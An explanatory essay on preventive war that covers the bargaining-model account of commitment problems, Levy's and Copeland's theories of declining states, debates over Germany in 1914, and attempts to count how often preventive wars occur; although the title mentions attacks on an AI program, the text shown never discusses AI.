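# How rare is preventive war? Declining states, the commitment problem, and forecasts of attacks on a leading AI program

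## What is preventive war, and why would a declining state fight one?

A preventive war is one that a state starts mainly to stop or reverse an expected shift in relative power against it. The state's leaders see a rival growing, expect to be in a worse position later, and prefer to fight now. Political scientists call the two sides the rising state and the declining state. Decline is relative, so a declining state may still be growing. Germany was getting stronger in 1914, but its leaders believed Russia was getting stronger faster.

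According to Levy's short essay *Preventive War*, leaders of a declining state fear losing a later war, losing bargaining leverage, and facing a rival whose demands keep growing along with its strength. He sums up their reasoning as "better now than later". In his account, the change in the two states' power matters more than their particular quarrel.

### Preemption, limited strikes and mixed motives

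Preventive war is easy to confuse with preemptive war, in which a state attacks first because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. The usual example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. A preempting state expects war within days whatever it does, and it gains by striking first. A state that fights preventively may face no planned attack. It gains by fighting in this decade instead of the next, and it would usually lose little by waiting another week.

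Governments have a reason to describe preventive attacks as preemptive, because self-defence is easier to claim against an imminent attack. When the United States and Israel struck Iran in February 2026, their targets included its nuclear and ballistic missile programs as well as its political and military leaders, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (2026). Stopping a nuclear program is a preventive aim. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the attack as a response to an imminent threat, saying that Israel was about to strike and that Iran would probably have responded by hitting American bases. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* explains that this is a claim of preemption.

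A preventive strike is a limited attack, smaller than a preventive war, meant to stop a rival from gaining a particular capability. Israel's raids on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian facility in 2007 are examples. The attacker hopes the conflict will end there, but the target can hit back and turn the strike into a war. A government that orders a strike presumably takes that risk into account.

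A state may also prefer war now because its neighbour is temporarily weak, even if it expects no decline of its own. The historian Paul Schroeder would also count some wars to rescue a collapsing international order as preventive, and other writers include wars to head off a loss of prestige. Levy limits the term to military responses to a shift in military power, because the wider definitions group too many different causes under one name.

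Levy also worries about calling any war "preventive", because the label mixes up a cause with an outcome and most wars have several causes. The preventive motive, the wish to fight now because later will be worse, may have been necessary for Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, but other things were necessary too. Levy can think of no war for which this motive was sufficient. He keeps the term for convenience and applies it to wars in which the preventive motive was the primary cause. Applying the word "mainly" in the definition therefore requires a judgment about each case, and historians can disagree about it.

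### Why war needs an explanation at all

A state's expectation that it will get weaker doesn't fully explain why it would fight, because war harms both sides and both know this beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) made this problem the starting point of what political scientists now call the bargaining model of war.

In his illustration, two players have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split or fight, in which case each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each of them. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

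In general, let the whole prize be worth 1, let *p* be the probability that state A wins a war, and let *a* and *b* be A's and B's losses from fighting, measured on the same scale. War is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Any division that gives A more than *p* − *a* and less than *p* + *b* is better than war for both. These divisions form the bargaining range, which has width *a* + *b*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. The range exists however lopsided the odds are, so even a weak state can do better with a deal than by fighting, though its share may be small.

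Fearon's argument requires three assumptions. There must be some true probability that each side would win, even if the two governments estimate it differently. Neither government can be risk-seeking, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. And the states must be able to divide the prize finely, or make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this last assumption matters less than it seems, even though some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided. Two states that want an indivisible prize could draw lots for it, at the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the destruction of a war. They don't because the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize.

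So if two calculating governments end up at war, something must have kept them from the bargain. Fearon thinks there are really only two candidates. One is private information. Suppose each player in the $100 game is certain of winning. Each then values war at $80, so no split of $100 can satisfy both. They can't clear up the mistake just by talking, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will have reason to break it later.

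Preemptive war can arise from a commitment problem. If whoever attacks first in the $100 game wins three times in four, attacking first is worth $75 minus $20, or $55, and no split gives both players that much. Both would still prefer an even split to a fight in which neither had the advantage of attacking first, but neither can trust the other to keep to the split. Fearon doubts that this problem alone has ever started a war. He does not find Europe's leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first. He thinks it more plausible that such an advantage narrows the bargaining range and makes other causes of war more dangerous.

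### How a power shift breaks the bargain

The usual explanation of preventive war is that the declining state attacks because it expects the rising state to attack it later. Fearon argues that this is incomplete, because the rising state does not want a war while it is still weak and so has a strong reason to offer concessions. It is also unclear why the rising state would attack later if there is always some bargain that both states prefer to war.

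In Fearon's own version, the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later. It would be satisfied with a division that reflected today's odds in a war, if that division lasted. But as those odds turn against it, the rising state will demand more, and the declining state will give in because fighting would be worse still. Both governments can foresee this. The rising state would gladly promise to stay moderate if that saved it from an attack, but no court or police force above the two states can hold it to its word, and once it is strong it will have no reason to keep it.

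In this account, the two governments agree about who is stronger and by how much, fully understand each other's aims, and both want to avoid the losses a war would bring.

Fearon's main historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and German and Austrian leaders thought this would endanger Austria-Hungary's survival. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon writes that the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He doesn't say that this logic caused the war on its own. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia, but the preventive motive made them much more willing to risk a war if it did not.

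The model also contains two possible ways to avoid war. If the declining state could bind itself to fight later rather than accept larger demands, its bargaining position would not get worse and it would have no need to fight now. But like the rising state, it can't make a binding promise, because when the time comes it will prefer to give in. Alternatively, the rising state could give away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals make matching gains, which lowered their incentive to attack it.

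Powell found the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, and he stated the general condition for it. Fighting breaks out if the amount the rising side could secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount that fighting would waste. The rising side can hand over everything there is to divide today, but it can't credibly promise to accept less in the future than it could then get by fighting. If what it hands over today plus what it can credibly promise for later is less than the declining side can win by force now, the declining side uses force.

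Powell explains preemption the same way. A state that negotiates instead of striking first gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is a sudden shift of power. In both preventive and preemptive war, the danger comes from large, fast shifts in power.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Two states divide a flow of benefits worth 1 in every period, forever. A benefit in the next period counts only δ times as much as the same benefit now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Either state can start a war in any period. The winner takes the whole flow for good and the loser gets nothing, but the war destroys a share *f* of the flow in that period and every later one. The declining state would win a war with probability *p*₁ in the first period and with a lower probability *p*₂ in any later period.

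This rests on more assumptions. Each state acts as one person would, is neutral about risk, and has no allies or third parties to consider. The two can divide the flow in any proportion and divide it again each period. Both know all the numbers. The shift in power is certain, permanent, and happens only once, and only a war can stop it. Arms cost nothing. Neither state can bind itself beyond the current period, and the rising state cannot hand over more than the current period's flow or give away the sources of its strength. In each period, the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or fights.

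If the declining state fights at once, it can expect *p*₁(1 − *f*)/(1 − δ). If it waits, a war in the next period will be worth only *p*₂(1 − *f*)/(1 − δ) to it. The rising state will then offer exactly that much and no more, because it makes the offers and knows that this is enough. What it can do to keep the peace today is to give up the whole of the current flow, which is worth 1. So the best that peace can bring the declining state is 1 + δ*p*₂(1 − *f*)/(1 − δ). War follows if fighting at once is worth more than this, and a little rearranging gives the condition

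*p*₁ − δ*p*₂ > (1 − δ)/(1 − *f*).

Fearon's inequality has the same form, except that war takes a fixed amount from each state instead of a lasting share of the flow.

Suppose δ is 0.9, *f* is 0.2 and *p*₁ is 0.7. The whole flow is worth 10 today, and a war would leave 8 of it. Fighting at once gives the declining state 0.7 × 8, or 5.6. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.6, the rising state will give it only 0.6 × 8, or 4.8, from the next period on, which is worth 4.32 today. With the 1 it could receive right away, peace is worth 5.32, which is less than 5.6, so the declining state fights.

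Both states would do better under a lasting agreement than in a war. An agreement that gave the declining state 65% of the flow would be worth 6.5 to it and 3.5 to the rising state, which can expect only 2.4 from war. But after the shift, the rising state can keep the peace by giving up only 48%, so it will give up no more than that.

With these numbers, the declining state attacks if *p*₂ falls below about 0.64. A fall of a little over six percentage points is enough to start a war that permanently destroys a fifth of everything. The rising state does not have to catch up, since the declining state attacks even at 0.63, where it would still be the clear favourite.

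The table shows how far this depends on the numbers chosen. It gives the level below which *p*₂ must fall for war to follow, starting each time from *p*₁ = 0.7. The only change in the last column is that the declining state makes the offers, as in Powell's own treatment of preventive war.

| Discount factor δ | Share destroyed *f* | Rising state makes the offers | Declining state makes the offers |
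|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | no fall is enough |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | no fall is enough |

Patience makes war more likely because a patient declining state gives more weight to the long future in which it will be weak, and a single generous concession today does little to make up for that. When the rising state makes the offers and both sides are patient enough, almost any lasting fall in the other state's power is enough to cause war.

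Who makes the offers matters even more. If the declining state makes them, it keeps everything that peace saves, even after the shift, so it has less to fear from waiting. With δ at 0.9 and *f* at 0.2, it then attacks only if its chance of winning will drop from 0.7 to below 0.39. Below that point Powell's general condition also holds, and there is war whoever makes the offers. If the chance will fall to between 0.39 and 0.64, the outcome depends on which state makes the offers. Real diplomacy has no rule about who makes them, so the six-point figure comes from the end of the range most favourable to war.

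The speed of the decline also matters. Suppose that the fall from 0.70 to 0.60 takes ten periods, at one point per period. The rising state can keep the peace by handing over about 63% of the flow at first and slightly less later, which is well within what it has. The same fall in a single step led to war because the declining state lost more at once than the rising state could make up for with what it had at the time. The model does not specify how long a period lasts in the real world, and this greatly affects which historical shifts count as fast.

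Assuming that arms cost nothing leaves out another reason for war. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find the expense unbearable. If it fights and wins, it can stop paying. Powell treats this as a separate mechanism and quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, about the Soviet Union's growing nuclear force. Eisenhower thought that the United States could maintain a deterrent, but he feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, it would have to consider starting a war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate", though the United States did not start one.

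### Many shifts, few wars

Many shifts in the balance of power have surely changed a state's chance of winning a war by more than six percentage points, though nobody can measure that chance so precisely. Most of the well-known shifts passed without a preventive war. Britain did not attack the United States when it was overtaken at the end of the nineteenth century. The United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union, and later China, from building nuclear weapons. Levy cites all three cases and thinks the real question is under what conditions a declining state does attack.

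Some cases in which a declining state did not attack are easier to explain than others. In the 1980s the Japanese and West German economies were growing fast relative to the American one, but Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, points out that the United States never considered either country a security threat. The shift was gradual, and neither country chose to turn its wealth into a powerful military or a nuclear arsenal, so by the reasoning above the United States had little reason to fight. It is much harder to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union over its bomb. A nuclear arsenal changes the balance of power quickly and greatly, and Eisenhower's letter shows that the president himself had thought through the case for war.

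Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, starts from realpolitik, the view that states act on power and interest alone. By its strict logic, a dominant power in decline should attack its challenger, yet power shifts have only sometimes led to war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, however, wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if he was right, his claim leaves out the power shifts that ended without war.

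## When do Levy and Copeland expect decline to lead to war?

Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) treats the preventive motive as a link between a shift in power and the outbreak of war. Other factors also affect whether leaders act on the motive. Leaders with a strong motive may still not go to war if an ally promises support or a chief of staff doubts that he can win.

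Levy expects the motive for preventive war to be stronger depending on how fast leaders think their state is declining, how far behind they expect it to end up, how likely they think a later war is, and how good they think their chances are of winning now with acceptable losses. Leaders can be wrong about any of these. He adds that it also matters how willing leaders are to take risks, how much influence the military has over policy, and whether trouble at home threatens the government.

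### What strengthens the motive

In a later essay, Levy turns this list into separate hypotheses. The larger the expected shift, the more the declining state will eventually have to concede, so he expects a shift to be more dangerous when the rival will overtake the declining state than when it will only narrow the gap. A smaller shift can still provoke an attack if the rival crosses a military threshold. Acquiring nuclear weapons is the clearest example, but Levy also mentions the Trans-Siberian Railway, which would let Russia send far more force to East Asia. Japan's worry about the railway contributed to its decision to attack Russia in 1904.

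A shift in power is more dangerous when leaders expect it to last. In the mid-1930s the British government expected Germany's military advantage to be temporary, and Levy considers this expectation the critical reason Britain chose appeasement.

Speed matters in the bargaining model because a rising state can compensate its rival for a slow decline but not for a sudden one. Levy gives two other reasons why speed might matter. Leaders don't know how far a rival will rise, so they guess from how fast it is growing. A fast rise also leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or reach an agreement.

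He also expects the motive to be stronger if the declining state thinks its rival will use its new strength against it, for instance because the two have a long rivalry or an unsettled border. This expectation makes no difference in the bargaining model, where any rising state will ask for more once it can. Levy's version better explains why a government might watch a friendly state grow without much alarm. Some leaders, at the other extreme, think war is coming whatever they do. Frederick the Great of Prussia believed this before the Seven Years' War, and Levy thinks his belief was a major reason the preventive motive was important in that war.

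Leaders have less motive for preventive war when they have another way to be secure. When Czechoslovakia agreed to sell arms to Egypt in 1955, Israeli leaders already believed a second war with Egypt was inevitable, and they had failed to get matching arms from France or the United States. Levy thinks both facts made them readier to attack. In his 1987 article, he suspected that great powers are reluctant to depend on allies for long, because alliances change with domestic politics and personalities. Rebuilding the economy might deal with the source of the problem, but it is slow. Levy left these alternatives out of his first analysis to study the motive by itself, but said a complete analysis would have to include them. His early hypotheses are therefore about when leaders will be tempted to attack, and don't predict that they will.

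Bismarck, the German chancellor, said that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death", and Levy agrees that the costs and risks of such a war can be substantial. Much depends on how other states would respond. But waiting is also risky. Levy cites experiments in which people take a bad bet to avoid a nearly certain loss but prefer to keep a nearly certain gain safe. If leaders behave the same way, a declining state will accept more risk than the expected costs and benefits justify, and a rising state will be careful. A. F. K. Organski, the founder of power transition theory, argued instead that the rising challenger starts the war.

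Levy does not give these factors weights or say how they combine, so a historian who knows the outcome can usually find one that fits it. Levy himself describes the literature as more a set of hypotheses than a developed theory. He also thinks nobody has worked out which kind of growth in a rival's power frightens leaders most. In the 1930s, for example, France worried about the German army while Britain worried about German bombers.

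### Why weaker states rarely attack

If the motive for preventive war becomes strong only when a state has a fairly good chance of winning now, then a state that is already weaker should seldom start one, however bleak its future looks. Levy draws this conclusion in both works. He writes that weaker states rarely adopt the strategy against a stronger adversary that is pulling further ahead, and names Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an important exception.

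The worked example in the previous section partly supports this. With the same numbers (a discount factor of 0.9, a fifth of the flow destroyed, and the rising state making the offers), a state with a 70% chance of winning attacks if it expects that chance to fall by a little over six percentage points, while a state with a 30% chance attacks only if it expects a fall of about eleven. A state with less than a 12.5% chance never attacks, even if it expects its chances to disappear, because war would bring it less than the rising state can hand over in a single period. But between 12.5% and 50%, a weaker state may find it rational to fight. Levy's "rarely" is a stronger claim than the model supports, and he offers it as a hypothesis without a count of cases.

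Levy disagrees with the model about states that are almost certain to win. In the model, a state that is 95% sure of winning will attack if it expects to lose just over three points, because each point lost weakens it in later bargaining. Levy thinks a state with an enormous lead has less reason to attack, because a weak but growing opponent is no immediate threat. His view seems closer to how governments behave. It would mean that the danger is greatest when the declining state is ahead but can already imagine losing.

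The argument about weaker states applies to preventive war, in which the attacker has to win. For a limited preventive strike, Levy instead considers whether it would do enough damage, how the target would respond, and how soon the target could rebuild. A weak state could perhaps destroy a single installation in a much stronger one, but it would then face the stronger state's response. If the target could rebuild within a few years, Levy thinks the benefit might be too short-lived to justify the risk.

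### Copeland's theory of major war

Levy credits the political scientist Dale Copeland with a more integrated theory. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Copeland calls it dynamic differentials theory because it combines the differences in power between states with the direction in which those differences are moving. It covers only major wars, which he defines as wars in which all the great powers fight all-out and at least one could lose its independence. He argues that the dominant military power typically starts such wars because it expects a deep and unavoidable decline.

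A strong state in decline is the most likely to start a war, because a rising state has every reason to wait and a weak one has little hope of winning. To judge whether decline is deep and unavoidable, Copeland distinguishes military power, economic power and potential power, which is the population, territory and resources that a state could turn into strength later. A state that is slipping militarily can recover by spending more on its forces if it has the larger economy and population. But if it has the best army and a smaller base to draw on than its rival, the rival will outbuild it in any long competition. Germany was in this position relative to Russia before both world wars.

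Whether a declining state attacks also depends on the number of great powers. In a multipolar system, which has three or more, it may have to fight several at once, and even if it beats its main rival, it may be too weak to face the others. It also has less need to fight, because it has a better chance of finding allies who could protect it later. Copeland therefore expects it to attack only if it is clearly stronger than each of the others individually. In a bipolar system, which has two great powers far ahead of everyone else, a declining state has only one opponent to beat, and no third power is strong enough to profit. Copeland thinks it may therefore attack even if it is equal to its rival or somewhat weaker. This departs from Levy's point about weaker states, although Levy accepts that a given shift is more dangerous in a bipolar system.

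In Copeland's theory, a state that expects a moderate decline may take a harder line instead of going to war, for example by starting a crisis to recover some of its position. To slow its decline, it knowingly accepts the risk that the crisis could get out of control. Copeland therefore tries to explain how much risk of major war leaders are willing to create, which lets him include crises that ended peacefully.

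Copeland spends the most space on Germany. He argues that fear of Russia's long-term growth drove German policy before 1914 and again before 1939, when he thinks many of the generals shared Hitler's view of the Russian danger. He also examines the start of the Cold War in 1945, the Berlin crises of 1948 and 1961, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He argues that the United States turned to containment because it feared how strong the Soviet Union could become, and that President Kennedy's government risked nuclear war over Cuba because Soviet missiles there would have shifted the balance of power. His shorter studies include the Napoleonic Wars, the Thirty Years' War, Carthage's war with Rome and Sparta's with Athens. He finds that the pattern holds across most of this history, under monarchies, dictatorships and democracies, and concludes that the trend in a state's power matters more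 than its kind of government.

### Germany and Russia in 1914

Both writers rely heavily on the case of 1914, which seems to support them. Germany had the strongest army in Europe. According to Levy, its military leaders were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come. But he says they feared that by 1917, when Russia would have finished its army reforms and modernized its railways, they might lose a two-front war against Russia and its ally France. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said in 1912 that he thought war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better".

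Copeland goes further than most historians. He argues that by July 1914 Germany's civilian leaders, including Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted a major war rather than a settlement that would leave Russia free to grow. In his account, they steered the crisis to make Russia look like the aggressor, and Bethmann's late appeals to Austria-Hungary for restraint were meant to put the blame on Russia and keep Britain out of the war.

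Some of the evidence fits this well, such as Bethmann's insistence to the generals that Russia must mobilize first. Levy explains that Bethmann was thinking about Britain's reaction and about the German Social Democrats, who he believed would vote money only for a defensive war. But a chancellor who merely thought war was possible would have had the same reasons to let Russia go first, so Bethmann's insistence doesn't show what he wanted.

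Other historians interpret Bethmann differently. Jarausch (1969), in *The illusion of limited war*, used the diary of Bethmann's assistant Kurt Riezler to argue that the chancellor was running a "calculated risk". Bethmann feared Russia's growth and closer cooperation between Britain and France. Hoping to split the opposing alliance, he backed a local war in which Austria-Hungary could defeat Serbia, and he accepted that it might become a continental one. The gamble failed, partly because Russia ordered general mobilization. In Jarausch's account, the fear of decline made German leaders reckless, but a Serbian defeat and a divided alliance would have satisfied them, whereas Copeland thinks only a war with Russia would have. They disagree about which outcome Bethmann preferred, and he never had to choose openly between them.

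Lieber, in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, agrees with Copeland that German leaders provoked the war deliberately but thinks they did it to dominate Europe. He also argues that they expected a long and bloody war. This would fit poorly with Levy's hypothesis that preventive war appeals when leaders expect to win with acceptable losses, unless German leaders thought the alternative was terrible. Ambition and fear are hard to separate here, since dominating Europe would also have freed Germany from worrying about Russia.

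Vasquez (2014), in *Was the first world war a preventive war?*, asks what evidence could settle that question. Some scholars require only that someone in the attacking government had a preventive motive, and Moltke's remark nearly meets that standard. Vasquez requires the preventive motive to be the primary cause, with other causes absent or clearly subordinate, and he checks this for individual German decision-makers in the summer of 1914. He names Copeland as the clearest exponent of the preventive interpretation, then offers an alternative explanation based on Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia.

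His standard is demanding, since few wars of any kind have a single dominant cause. But it is a fair test of Copeland's claim that fear of decline drove the decision. Bethmann's later account would not meet it. During the war he told the liberal politician Conrad Haussmann that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense", but he also blamed imperial rivalry, the coalition against Germany and the decline of Austria-Hungary.

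The years before 1914 are hard to explain by decline alone. Mulligan (2014), in *Restraints on preventive war before 1914*, finds that the great powers considered preventive war several times between 1871 and 1913 and that civilian and military leaders rejected it each time. His cases include a war scare in 1875, demands by German and Austrian staff officers in 1886–88 to attack France and Russia, and the Moroccan crisis of 1905–06. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war to Japan, so Germany probably had better odds than it would have again. Levy notes that German leaders also turned down military pressure for war in 1909 and 1912. He thinks the pressure was much stronger by 1914, partly because civilian leaders knew little about military planning and deferred to the generals.

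Copeland can answer that in 1905 Germany's decline did not yet look so deep and its preparations were incomplete. This is reasonable, but it makes his theory depend on judgments about timing that are easier to make in hindsight. Dong Sun Lee gives more weight to military strategy. He argues that the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's plan for a war of rapid manoeuvre, shaped both its preventive motive and its opportunities for diplomacy with Russia. He also compares 1914 with earlier power shifts that passed peacefully, which is useful because a study of 1914 alone leaves out declines that did not end in war.

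### Why didn't Russia wait?

If Germany feared how strong Russia would be by 1917, Russia should have avoided a fight until then. In the bargaining model, the rising state concedes as much as it must to avoid war until it is stronger. But Russia backed Serbia and mobilized in 1914. Levy's essay treats Russia's choice as an open question. He suggests that one side may have misjudged the shift in power, that the two sides may have been looking at different parts of military power, or that domestic politics may have mattered more than either.

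Levy and Mulligan argue in *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target* (2017) that most Russian leaders hoped to avoid a confrontation, but feared that Russia would lose its influence in the Balkans if it failed to support Serbia. The simple model leaves out this risk because it assumes that a rising state that concedes loses only the current period's benefits and then grows on schedule. Russia's future position also depended partly on its friends, and it might have had fewer of them by 1917 if it had given way over Serbia, even with a bigger army.

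Russian leaders may also have been less sure than German leaders that time favored Russia. In an essay discussed in a forum published by H-Diplo/ISSF (2017), an online network for diplomatic historians, the historian Marc Trachtenberg accepts that German leaders thought in preventive terms but finds numerous parallels among Russian and French leaders. Two rivals can each believe they are declining relative to the other, although by any single measure at most one of them can be. Levy suggested in 1987 that this happens when one of them misjudges the trend or when they measure power differently. France and Prussia may have been in this position in 1870. Fearon's account of the commitment problem doesn't depend on such a mistake, because both governments see the same shift coming. If Trachtenberg is right, 1914 is a less pure example of the commitment problem than political scientists usually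 assume.

### Where they differ, and what Copeland's cases can show

Levy thinks that any state declining relative to a particular rival may feel the preventive motive, though he expects it most often in leading states. He also gives weight to hostile intentions, the influence of generals and the character of leaders. In *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008), he rejects the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars but finds it plausible that they are more reluctant to. Copeland's theory is about dominant powers and the largest wars. He argues that a declining state can't know what its rival will want in twenty years, so even a friendly rival may be dangerous, and that most leaders in the same position would act similarly.

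Levy and Copeland differ most over how far decline can explain war. Levy knows of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient. Copeland doesn't claim that every decline leads to war, but he thinks deep and unavoidable decline in a state strong enough to attack is nearly sufficient.

Copeland's cases can show that the states that started major wars were usually strong and afraid of decline. They can't easily show how often such states start major wars, because he chose the cases for being major wars or serious crises. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that there have been ten major wars and that a declining dominant power started every one. Copeland's evidence would look the same whether twelve dominant powers had ever faced such a decline or a hundred had, but a forecast of war based on his theory would be right ten times in twelve in the first case and wrong nine times in ten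 in the second.

The Cold War cases help a little in testing Copeland's theory, because they include fear of decline without war. They also count somewhat against it, because he expects a declining state to start a war most readily in a bipolar system, yet neither superpower attacked the other in some forty years. Copeland can reply that nuclear weapons made war more destructive, and that the risk of war did rise when his theory predicted it would. But that risk is hard to measure because it never led to a war, and knowing that it rose and fell reveals little about how high it was.

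Levy noted in 1987 that a study of declining states would bear on whether decline is sufficient for war, and that a complete analysis would also need cases in which the balance of power was not changing. The important cases for estimating how often decline leads to war are the declines that are little studied because nothing happened. Researchers would have to search them for the same private fears that Copeland found in the German archives. Mulligan's four occasions are a start, but he chose them because leaders had seriously discussed an attack, so his list would also omit declines in which nobody proposed one. Including those declines would lower the estimate further.

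## How are preventive wars identified and counted?

The frequency of preventive war can mean the share of wars that are preventive or the share of power shifts that end in preventive war. People often confuse the two, and they can be very different. A forecaster judging whether a particular declining state will attack needs the share of power shifts that end in preventive war, but most published counts give the share of wars.

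The table describes an imaginary history of 2,000 pairs of states, each observed for 25 years.

| | Preventive war | Other war | No war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large power shift | 12 | 8 | 380 | 400 |
| No large power shift | 0 | 20 | 1,580 | 1,600 |
| Total | 12 | 28 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Of the 40 wars in this history, 12 (30%) were preventive. But only 3% of the 400 large power shifts ended in preventive war, so a forecaster who predicted one after every shift would be wrong 97% of the time. Power shifts still made war more likely. Pairs with a large shift went to war, for any reason, 5% of the time, compared with 1.25% for other pairs.

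The share of power shifts that lead to preventive war is the share of wars that are preventive, multiplied by the number of wars and divided by the number of power shifts. With 40 wars, 30% of them preventive, and 400 power shifts, that is 30% × 40 ÷ 400, or 3%. Historians have reasonably good lists of wars but no agreed list of power shifts.

### Counting the wars

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined the 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997, meaning those with more than a thousand battle casualties. He used existing databases to identify which side made the first major attack and which side was "revisionist", meaning that it wanted to overturn the status quo, rather than studying the leaders' reasons in each war. He assumed that any other state was satisfied with the status quo. If such a state attacked a revisionist, he inferred that it had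 felt compelled to fight and counted the war as preemptive or preventive.

| Attacker | Target | Wars | Preemptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo power | Revisionist | 15 | Yes |
| Status quo power | Status quo power | 2 | Probably |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | 9 | Possibly |
| Revisionist | Status quo power | 53 | No |

The 15 clear cases are 19% of the wars, and adding the 11 uncertain ones brings the total to 33%. To narrow this range, Lindley compared the attackers' strength. On average, the attacker had 45% of the two sides' combined power in the clear cases, while revisionists that attacked status quo powers had 70%. From these averages he estimated that about eight of the uncertain wars belonged with the clear cases. His best estimate is therefore 23 wars, or 29%.

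This last step is doubtful for preventive wars. Lindley treats weakness as a sign that a state had to fight at a bad moment, which may be true of preemption. But Levy and Copeland expect a preventive attacker to be strong and to attack while it is still ahead. Lindley's comparison would misclassify such a state as an ordinary aggressor.

Lindley's rule also has no category for a state that is both revisionist and afraid of decline. Japan in 1941 was trying to conquer China and also expected to fall further behind the United States. The rule makes errors in the other direction too. It counts the Vietnam War as preemptive or preventive because the databases list the United States as the initiator and North Vietnam as the revisionist. Lindley knew that many analysts would object, but he left the coding alone because correcting only the cases that looked odd to him could have biased the result.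 He expected the mistakes to cancel out, and they may, but with only 15 clear cases, three or four mistakes would matter.

The databases also don't record how soon the attacker expected to be attacked, so Lindley could not separate preventive wars from preemptive ones. His 29% includes both, so the preventive share must be lower if his coding is otherwise right. He also warns that a large share of wars can still be a small number of wars. His estimates range from 15 to 23 wars in about 180 years, or one every eight to twelve years.

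The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow instead tried to establish the attackers' motives from histories and documents. *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests* (Lebow 2013) covers 94 wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers. He finds that standing, meaning a state's rank and prestige, was a motive in 62 of them, security in 19, revenge in 11 and material interest in 8. Some wars had more than one motive.

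Preventive wars can be only some of the 19 that Lebow coded as security wars. In *The Past and Future of War*, he interpreted "security" broadly, to be fair to theorists who think it causes most wars. The category includes preventive and preemptive wars and any war to preserve territory, independence or a regime. At most a fifth of all the wars he coded were therefore preventive. He gave security equal weight with standing for the First World War, although he thinks standing mattered more, and he put Hitler's wars of aggression under "other" because he thinks they defy rational explanation. Copeland would call both world wars preventive.

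Lebow adds that none of the 19 security wars was associated with a power transition. This is weaker evidence against the theory of preventive war than it seems, because a power transition requires one state to overtake another, while a state can have a preventive motive when the gap is only closing. Levy expects even limited shifts to provoke some attacks.

A newer data set covers 88 uses of force since 1945. Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, finds no evidence in many of these cases that the attacking leaders had tried to assess the balance of power. If they had not, they are unlikely to have attacked because they expected it to shift against them.

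In *Putin's Preventive War*, which reviews what scholars believe about the prevalence of preventive wars, Posen (2025) is more impressed by how often they occur. The website Russia Matters summarizes his view as "preventive war is historically common for declining great powers," but in the selection it published, he concludes only that the historical evidence confirms that such wars happen. His notable examples since 1945 are China's intervention in Korea in 1950, Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. A list of examples can't show what share of power shifts lead to preventive war.

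Which wars are counted as preventive also affects other conclusions. According to *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, no democracy had started a preventive war by 1992. Posen codes Israel's 1956 attack as one, and anyone who accepts that coding has to reject the claim.

### Do historians miss some of them?

Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) found only three preemptive wars in about a hundred years: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the 1967 war between Israel and Egypt. Reiter counted only preemptive wars, so his count doesn't show that preventive wars are rare. If Reiter is right, most of the wars in Lindley's combined category were probably preventive, unless Lindley miscoded them. The political scientist Richard Betts has argued that preventive wars are also rare.

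*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon research office, disputes both conclusions. The government blacked out the author's name, but the study is probably by George Quester, a University of Maryland political scientist who published the article *Two Hundred Years of Preemption* in 2007.

Quester thinks people undercount preventive wars for moral reasons. They don't want to credit a dictator with an ordinary fear of his neighbours, so they remember his wars as simple aggression. For example, he argues that Germany invaded Norway in 1940 largely because it thought Britain and France were about to invade it. People are also reluctant to remember that democracies have planned to start wars. He says they tend to forget the evidence that France considered attacking Nazi Germany, or dismiss it as apocryphal. They treat the evidence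 about Poland the same way, because although it wasn't a democracy, its government was less obnoxious than Germany's.

Reclassifying the invasion of Norway would add a preemptive war to the list. The French and Polish plans would not add any wars, because neither country attacked, but they would add cases in which a government considered a preventive war and decided against it. So Quester's evidence suggests that leaders consider preventive war more often than political scientists say, but much of it is also evidence of restraint.

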